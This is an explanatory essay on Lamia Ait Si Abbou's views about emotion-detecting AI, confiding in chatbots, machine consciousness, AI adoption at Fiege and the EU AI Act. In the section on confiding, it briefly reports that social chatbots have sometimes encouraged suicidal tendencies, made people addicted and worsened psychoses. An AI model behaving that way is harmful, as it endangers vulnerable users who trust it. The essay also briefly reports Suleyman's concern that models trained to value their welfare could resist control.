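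Detecting an emotion, imitating one and having one are easy to confuse. Software that labels a caller's voice "angry" detects an emotion, correctly or not. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry to hear that" imitates one, and may not have detected anything. To have an emotion, a machine would have to feel something. Engineers can also build in a state that only affects the machine's behavior as an emotion would. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, mention a robot for a trip to Mars with a built-in "fear" to make it cautious. The robot can avoid a cliff without feeling afraid of it.

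Ait Si Abbou told Kümmerlen of the logistics newspaper DVZ in February 2024 that a machine can still affect people by simulating a kind of empathy. She said the simulation triggers emotions in the person, the machine responds to those emotions, and the exchange changes how the person behaves. She also said that Amazon was testing humanoid robots that could smile and speak, and that in first experiments people accepted them much more readily than robots without these abilities.

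Rosalind Picard founded the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s under the name affective computing. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar date its breakthrough to around 2010, when face recognition had improved and wearable sensors could measure heart rate, skin resistance and other bodily changes.

### From a face to a label

Emotion detection software turns a recording of a face, a voice or the pulse at the wrist into numbers. These may describe how the pitch of a voice rises and falls during a sentence, or which facial muscles have moved. Many systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which divides facial expressions into numbered "action units". Action unit 1, for example, raises the inner ends of the eyebrows. *Emotion und Verhalten* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Universität Mainz, introduces both the voice and the face measurements.

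Next, a trained model gives each emotion on a fixed list a score s. A common formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

If the scores are 2 for anger, 1 for sadness and 0 for a neutral face, the software outputs 67% anger, 24% sadness and 9% neutral. The percentages always add up to 100, even if the person feels something that isn't on the list, such as embarrassment.

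The model learned its scores from labelled examples. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar describe how researchers collect photographs from the internet and often recruit people through online platforms to rate them. The raters usually can't ask the person in the photograph what he or she felt. A model that matched their labels perfectly would therefore have learned how a face looks to strangers, which may differ from what the person felt.

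### Do machines read people better than people do?

Ait Si Abbou calls it a "bold theory" that machines are starting to understand people. In the HTGF interview, she said one might even say that they do so better than humans. Her publisher, Droemer Knaur, went further, saying that some AI already reads feelings better than people do, thanks to high-resolution cameras and extremely sensitive sensors that pick up facial expressions, gestures and brain waves.

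Better sensors would be a decisive advantage if each emotion produced its own visible sign. The psychologist Paul Ekman comes close to claiming that it does. *Gefühle Vermessen* (2025) explains that he treats certain universal expressions as truthful and culturally learned ones as possibly deceptive. He also describes micro-expressions, which appear for a fraction of a second when people are controlling their faces and supposedly reveal what they really feel. A fast camera could catch many that a human observer would miss.

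But the theory is disputed. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that people sometimes smile when happy and scowl when angry, more often than chance would predict. But people often express the same emotion with different faces, and often make the same face when feeling different emotions.

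An invented example shows why this matters. In 1,000 moments at an office, people are angry in 100 and scowl in 30 of these. In the other 900 they scowl 90 times, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. The probability that someone who scowls is angry is then

P(angry | scowl) = 30 / (30 + 90) = 25%

A camera that detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one as anger would be wrong three times out of four, and would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments. Information about the situation would help in a way that a sharper camera wouldn't. A colleague might know, for example, that the person has just lost a contract. The review shows that a face alone is weak evidence of emotion. It doesn't show that detecting emotions is impossible, because software can also combine several signals.

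Language models have done better on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. The questions describe a situation and ask, for example, what someone is likely to feel or how best to deal with a colleague's anger. The models averaged 81% correct answers, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in earlier validation studies. The six included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which more capable models have long since replaced.

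This supports part of her theory, because the models answered questions about emotions better than most people who took the tests. However, the test writers had already picked out the relevant facts and written them down, and there was no face or voice to interpret. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can identify what a particular person feels during a conversation.

In the HTGF interview, Ait Si Abbou's evidence was mainly that people tell chatbots intimate secrets and feel understood. That shows how people respond to chatbots, but a sympathetic answer can make someone feel understood even if it rests on a wrong guess. She also said in the interview that the technology was "still right at the beginning".

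Some uses don't depend on reading feelings. Droemer Knaur mentions the early detection of Parkinson's disease from facial expressions. Parkinson's can make a face less mobile, and a camera can measure that.

### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law's preamble justifies the ban partly by the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, much the same faults that Barrett and colleagues found in the evidence on faces. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse.

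The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban doesn't cover software that only analyses the wording of an email. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera that warns a tired driver. A call centre may not use voice analysis to monitor its employees' moods, but the ban doesn't stop it from analysing callers' anger. The ban also doesn't cover Ait Si Abbou's example from market research, in which a computer reads test viewers' reactions to an advertisement, unless the viewers are taking part as employees or students. The Act generally treats emotion recognition that it doesn't ban as high-risk, which brings other duties.

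### Confiding in a machine

Ait Si Abbou told HTGF that people trust AI with their secrets "because we know that it won't tell anyone else." She thought AI was filling a gap, since people have less and less time and energy for each other's problems.

She was right that people would confide in AI. Doering (2026) writes in *Die romantische Liebe zu KI-Gefährten* that people now use AI as an adviser, confidant, friend and lover, and that press reports and studies document romantic relationships lasting months or years. Rödder (2026) recounts in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that the companion app Replika began when its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, started coding a chatbot to replace her best friend, who had died in a car accident in 2015. Kuyda wants industry standards, not lawmakers, to guide how AI therapy apps develop.

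Secrets told to a chatbot may not be safe, because the company behind it usually stores the conversations. In *Replika* (2024), the Mozilla Foundation, which reviews products for privacy, put a warning on the app.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI showed what can happen to such records. The company offered AI companions and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced the bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

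In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than 32 million dollars, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who confided in one company's chatbot may therefore find that another company holds their conversations.

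Ait Si Abbou's "we know" is too strong for a belief that depends on who owns the company. She may only have been describing why people trust these systems, though, and she named privacy as a risk in the same interview. Her advice in *Keine Panik* to find out what happens to one's data before using a service is a better guide than her remark about trust.

Asked whether such conversations were good or bad for people, she said it was too early to tell and called for social research. Findings since then are mixed. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar cite studies in which social chatbots reduced loneliness and sometimes helped with mild mental health problems, but they also report that chatbots have sometimes encouraged suicidal tendencies, made people addicted and worsened psychoses. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes a study of about 1,000 users by OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy ChatGPT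 users were lonelier and had less contact with other people. This doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often.

### Machine consciousness

HTGF asked Ait Si Abbou in 2023 whether AI would become conscious. "Not with today's knowledge," she replied, adding that it was too early to predict the coming decades. Eight months later she told Kümmerlen that she did not believe AI could develop consciousness, but she gave no reason for the firmer answer.

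Her earlier remarks fit the cautious answer better. In 2021 she pointed out that nobody yet knows how human consciousness arises. If so, it is hard to be sure what a machine would need to be conscious, or whether any machine could be. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar trace this difficulty to an 1872 lecture by the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond, who placed consciousness beyond the limits of what science can know.

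AI companies also disagree about whether AI can be conscious or suffer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, employs a researcher who examines AI systems for signs of consciousness, according to heise online's *Missing Link*. In October 2026 the company announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

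Suleyman has also called protecting the models' welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters. That could happen even if the models never feel anything.

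## Choosing and introducing AI in a company

As head of technology at Fiege, Ait Si Abbou had more ideas for using AI than people to build them. She wanted the ideas to come from employees, because she thought they were the first to notice problems in their daily work. To choose among the ideas, she set up a procedure called the "AI demand process". She described it to Kümmerlen in 2024 and again in *Investing In AI Means Investing In the Future* (2025), an interview published by the executive search firm Egon Zehnder.

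### The AI demand process

A department with an idea enters it on a central platform. It briefly describes the use case, meaning the one specific task for which it wants AI, and gives some first thoughts on whether the project would pay. The data and AI team then examines the proposal, since the people who make it often don't know what building it would require. The team asks five main questions:

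- What is the benefit?
- Who benefits, and how much?
- How feasible is the solution?
- What kind of data does it involve, and who owns that data?
- How much effort will it take?

The team regularly discusses the proposals with other IT experts, and sometimes with business units, managing directors or, in her time, Ait Si Abbou. Ideas that are easy to carry out and promise a large effect come first. Fiege also keeps a record of every use of AI, trains the people who will work with the software, and checks each use against data protection rules and ethical concerns. Ait Si Abbou said the company needed this overview to comply with the EU AI Act.

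An invented example shows how the questions can rank two proposals. The first would automate weekly reports across the group. Ait Si Abbou considers automating reports a quick way to free up time, because employees in most companies regularly copy figures from several systems into Excel, analyse them a little and email the result. The second is a special tool for one warehouse that packs glassware.

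| Question | Weekly reports | Glassware tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1.5 hours a week per department | 60 hours a week |
| Who benefits | 120 departments | One warehouse |
| Feasibility | High, because the steps rarely change | Medium, because the glasses vary in shape |
| Data and owner | The company's own figures | Product data owned by a customer |
| Effort | 1,500 hours to build, plus 5 hours per department to connect it | 1,200 hours to build |

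The number of weeks before a project has saved as many hours as it cost is

T = (F + nc) / (ns)

where F is the effort to build the software, n the number of departments that use it, c the effort to connect each one and s the hours each saves per week. The report software takes (1,500 + 600) / 180, or about 12 weeks. The glassware tool takes 1,200 / 60, or 20 weeks, so the reports come first. If only one department used the report software, it would take 19 years to pay off. This is why Ait Si Abbou favours use cases that a company can scale, and told Kümmerlen that Fiege had to avoid building special solutions.

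The warehouse team has good reason to disagree. The report software saves them 1.5 hours a week, while their own tool would save 60. Delaying that tool by a year would lose them about 3,100 hours. Ait Si Abbou acknowledged that everyone thinks their own request is the most important. Explaining the choice doesn't recover the lost hours, but she said it helps prevent frustration.

The result also depends heavily on c, the hours needed to connect each department. Fiege's business units are independent, and she called the group's IT "complex and heterogeneous", so a project that looks scalable from headquarters can turn out to need a special solution for every branch. If connecting each department took 50 hours instead of 5, the reports would need 42 weeks to save as many hours as they took to set up, and the glassware tool would be the better choice.

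### What Fiege tried

Fiege's clearest result came from a transport project that tested more flexible route planning at two branches. Ait Si Abbou told Kümmerlen that the branches needed fewer lorries because they could fill each one better, but she gave no figures. The branches were to start with more data and add AI afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from the data alone. Fiege planned to extend the trial to other branches.

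She saw even more potential in staff planning, but thought it would be harder to introduce everywhere because the volume of goods can change quickly. AI forecasts well when conditions are fairly steady, she said, but irregular events such as strikes can distort the data. Engineers have to find these outliers and remove them from the analysis.

By January 2025 Fiege was testing Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, with about 200 people, roughly 1% of its workforce. Ait Si Abbou said the trial was meant to find out how effective Copilot was, but did not yet report a result. At the company's first hackathon, teams combining IT and human resources staff worked on a chatbot to answer employees' questions. She called the event a great success because the two groups understood each other's problems better afterwards, though some participants got no further than designing a prototype.

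When she left, FIEGE credited her with creating structures for governing AI and a blueprint for strategically important use cases, which later projects can build on. All these accounts come from her or the company, and none includes a measured saving.

### Communication, speed and the cost of waiting

Ait Si Abbou told Egon Zehnder that transformation is "80% communication and 20% building infrastructure". She said people expect AI to work as soon as they switch it on, and are disappointed when it first needs adapting to the company's own data. They also need to know what it will mean for their jobs. The split is a rule of thumb, but the consultant Eric Kutcher gives a similar one in McKinsey's *How the best CEOs are meeting the AI moment*, where he calls the change 80% business transformation and 20% technology.

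She also argues that technology develops quickly but companies put it to use slowly, and that it affects employees only once their company uses it. The consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) offers some support, since the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37% even though the models had improved a great deal. Ait Si Abbou gives the same figure on her podcast and contrasts it with the nearly nine in ten organisations that use AI regularly.

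In a June 2026 survey of 1,037 employees in Germany, reported in Saatkorn's *Studie*, almost half said they used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. The software company Escriba commissioned the survey and may have an interest in the result. If the figure is roughly right, a central approval process has a weakness, because a department waiting for its proposal to reach the top of the list can use a chatbot without approval. In McKinsey's *How CEOs are leading through the AI shift*, Andrew Schlossberg, who runs the investment company Invesco, advises against both complete control from the top and leaving everything to staff.

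Her claim that inaction costs more than early investment is harder to test. She told Egon Zehnder that foundations may not show an immediate return, and admitted that the cost of doing nothing is difficult to quantify. Suppose a company can build a data platform now for 3 million euros, or in three years for 2 million because the technology has become cheaper. Waiting saves it 1 million euros, so it should build now if the delay would cost it 500,000 euros a year in lost savings and customers, but wait if the delay would cost only 200,000 a year.

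Her argument therefore depends on a number she says is hard to find. McKinsey's 37% doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't compare companies that invested early with similar ones that waited. Her advice to technology chiefs is more cautious than the slogan. She tells them to keep calm when the board asks about AI and not to choose use cases for marketing.

### Jobs

An audience member once asked Ait Si Abbou what people would do once software had replaced them. Years later, she told Kümmerlen that she did not expect everyone to lose their job to a robot, because people would still be needed to build and maintain machines and to think of new uses for them. She also expected Germany's ageing population to reduce the number of people in work by about four million by 2030, a gap she thought the country could not close without automation.

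Machines need people, but usually fewer than they replace. The report software in the example saves 180 hours a week, the work of four or five full-time employees. If it took 180 hours a week to maintain, the company would have no reason to build it. New uses could create more jobs, but nobody can predict how many.

She gave no source for the four million. Any such forecast depends on how many people move to Germany and when older employees retire, both of which can change within a few years. Even if the number is right, a national labour shortage does not protect every worker's job. For example, a company might have 100 office workers and 100 lorry drivers. If ten of each retire and software takes over the work of 20 office workers, the company has lost 20 people and needs 20 fewer, but it has ten office workers too many and ten drivers too few.

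Ait Si Abbou thinks automating reports frees up time quickly, but in a logistics company this is office work and may not ease the shortage of drivers. *AI application areas in logistics*, published by the Munich trade fair transport logistic, notes that this shortage is growing and that self-driving lorries do not yet solve it. Her example of route planning supports her case better, because a company that fills its lorries better needs fewer drivers.

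She has since warned companies against using AI mainly to cut staff. According to the notes to her podcast, the hope of large job cuts is the most damaging illusion about AI agents, and up to 30% of workers laid off because of AI may have to be rehired within three years. Those layoffs would be an expensive mistake for employers, though at least 70% of the workers laid off would not be needed back.

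### Five principles and the AI Act

Ait Si Abbou told Kümmerlen that companies work with five principles for AI: transparency, trustworthiness, robustness, data protection and fairness. By transparency she means that users know which data a company collects about them and why, and that the company labels its AI applications. Robust software does not give a completely different prediction just because one thing has changed or gone wrong. Data protection rules out facial recognition surveillance, for example. Fairness means that software must not discriminate against women or against people because of their skin colour or background.

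Ait Si Abbou did not define trustworthiness, and FIEGE's published guidelines list explainability in its place, requiring that people can understand AI-based decisions and recommendations. "We will consider only those applications that meet these five requirements," she said in International Transport Journal's *Fiege's five AI rules*.

A strict reading of this would exclude a lot of software. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produces one sentence rather than another, so under that reading Fiege could hardly have tested Copilot. A looser reading, in which employees must be able to check an answer against its sources, would allow it.

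The journal reports that Fiege based its guidelines on the AI Act. Fiege's principles apply to every application, however, while the Act's duties depend on the risk. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* explains that the Act bans some uses, allows high-risk ones under strict conditions and requires transparency about certain others. The Act imposes hardly any duties on software that plans how to load pallets, though Fiege would still expect such software to be robust and explainable.

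The Act classes recruiting software as high-risk. Its provider has to manage risks, check the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses it has to put competent people in charge of that oversight and monitor how the system performs. Human oversight is a central duty in the Act. It is not one of Fiege's five principles, although the company promises in its guidelines to keep people at the centre.

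Staff-planning software is also high-risk if it assigns tasks according to each worker's past behaviour. Software that only forecasts how many workers a warehouse will need on a given day probably isn't.

Companies now have longer to prepare for the high-risk rules because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

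| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including emotion recognition at work, and the duty to promote staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruiting software | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement gives employers 16 more months to meet these duties for software that sorts applications. During that time, German equal treatment law still forbids them to reject applicants because of their sex. But a rejected applicant may never find out that the software marked her down, so it's important to check the software beforehand.

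The amendment also relaxed the rule on training. Companies must still take measures to improve their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). This suits Ait Si Abbou's approach. She told Egon Zehnder that compulsory training can be difficult, especially in Germany, and that hackathons work better than traditional courses. But a hackathon only reaches those who take part, so a company that gives Copilot to thousands of employees will also need other measures.

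### Her advice since 2025

Ait Si Abbou's podcast *AI and the Executive Table* began in May 2026 and had reached 23 episodes by November. In the second episode, *People & Transformation*, she and her co-host Amanda Rajkumar discuss why employees hesitate to use AI. They argue that middle managers are overwhelmed rather than opposed to change and need time to experiment. They also warn that people will not try new tools if a mistake can damage their careers.

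Later episodes, with co-host Pascal, deal more with what goes wrong in AI projects. Two discuss research by Johannes Habel and colleagues on managers' illusions about AI agents, which included a survey of 167 technical experts. In one large company programme, only about 10% of the automated tasks needed agents based on language models, and simpler tools could handle the rest. This fits Ait Si Abbou's work at Telekom, where her team could use fixed rules for the regular part of a process. The survey records what technical experts think managers get wrong, and managers might blame the experts instead.

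According to the same research, a successful trial is hard to repeat elsewhere because processes that look alike often use different data and IT systems. This is the problem of a high c in the report example. Relying on enthusiastic employees is also risky, according to the research, if they have no time or authority to change how people work. Fiege's process avoided part of this problem because employees proposed the ideas but a central team chose among them.

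Another warning in the podcast is that companies should not start with a master plan for AI agents, because agents are a means of carrying out a business strategy. This one is more awkward for Ait Si Abbou because her consultancy, Scailers, helps executives draw up AI strategies. The advice and the consultancy's work are compatible if the AI strategy starts from the business. The test given in the podcast is whether the proposal would still be convincing without the word "AI".

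She and Pascal also want boards to use AI to question their own forecasts. They cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), who found that help from an AI system made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The podcast suggests that executives choose one kind of decision they make often, state their expectations as probabilities and keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

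(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An executive who gives a new service a 70% chance of success scores 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, and a lower score is better. One result proves little, but after several dozen the board can see whose confidence it should trust. The podcast goes too far in claiming that people and AI together "always" forecast better than either alone, which no set of test questions could establish.

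The podcast's episode on call centres is less independent than some others, because Ait Si Abbou made it with Genesys, which sells call-centre software, and her guest was one of the company's senior vice presidents.

In a quick-fire episode, the hosts say the question a board most urgently has to settle is who is personally accountable when a decision based on AI goes wrong. Fiege's five questions cover who owns the data and who benefits, but not who is accountable. A company could add this as a sixth question and refuse to approve a use case until a named person has accepted accountability for it.
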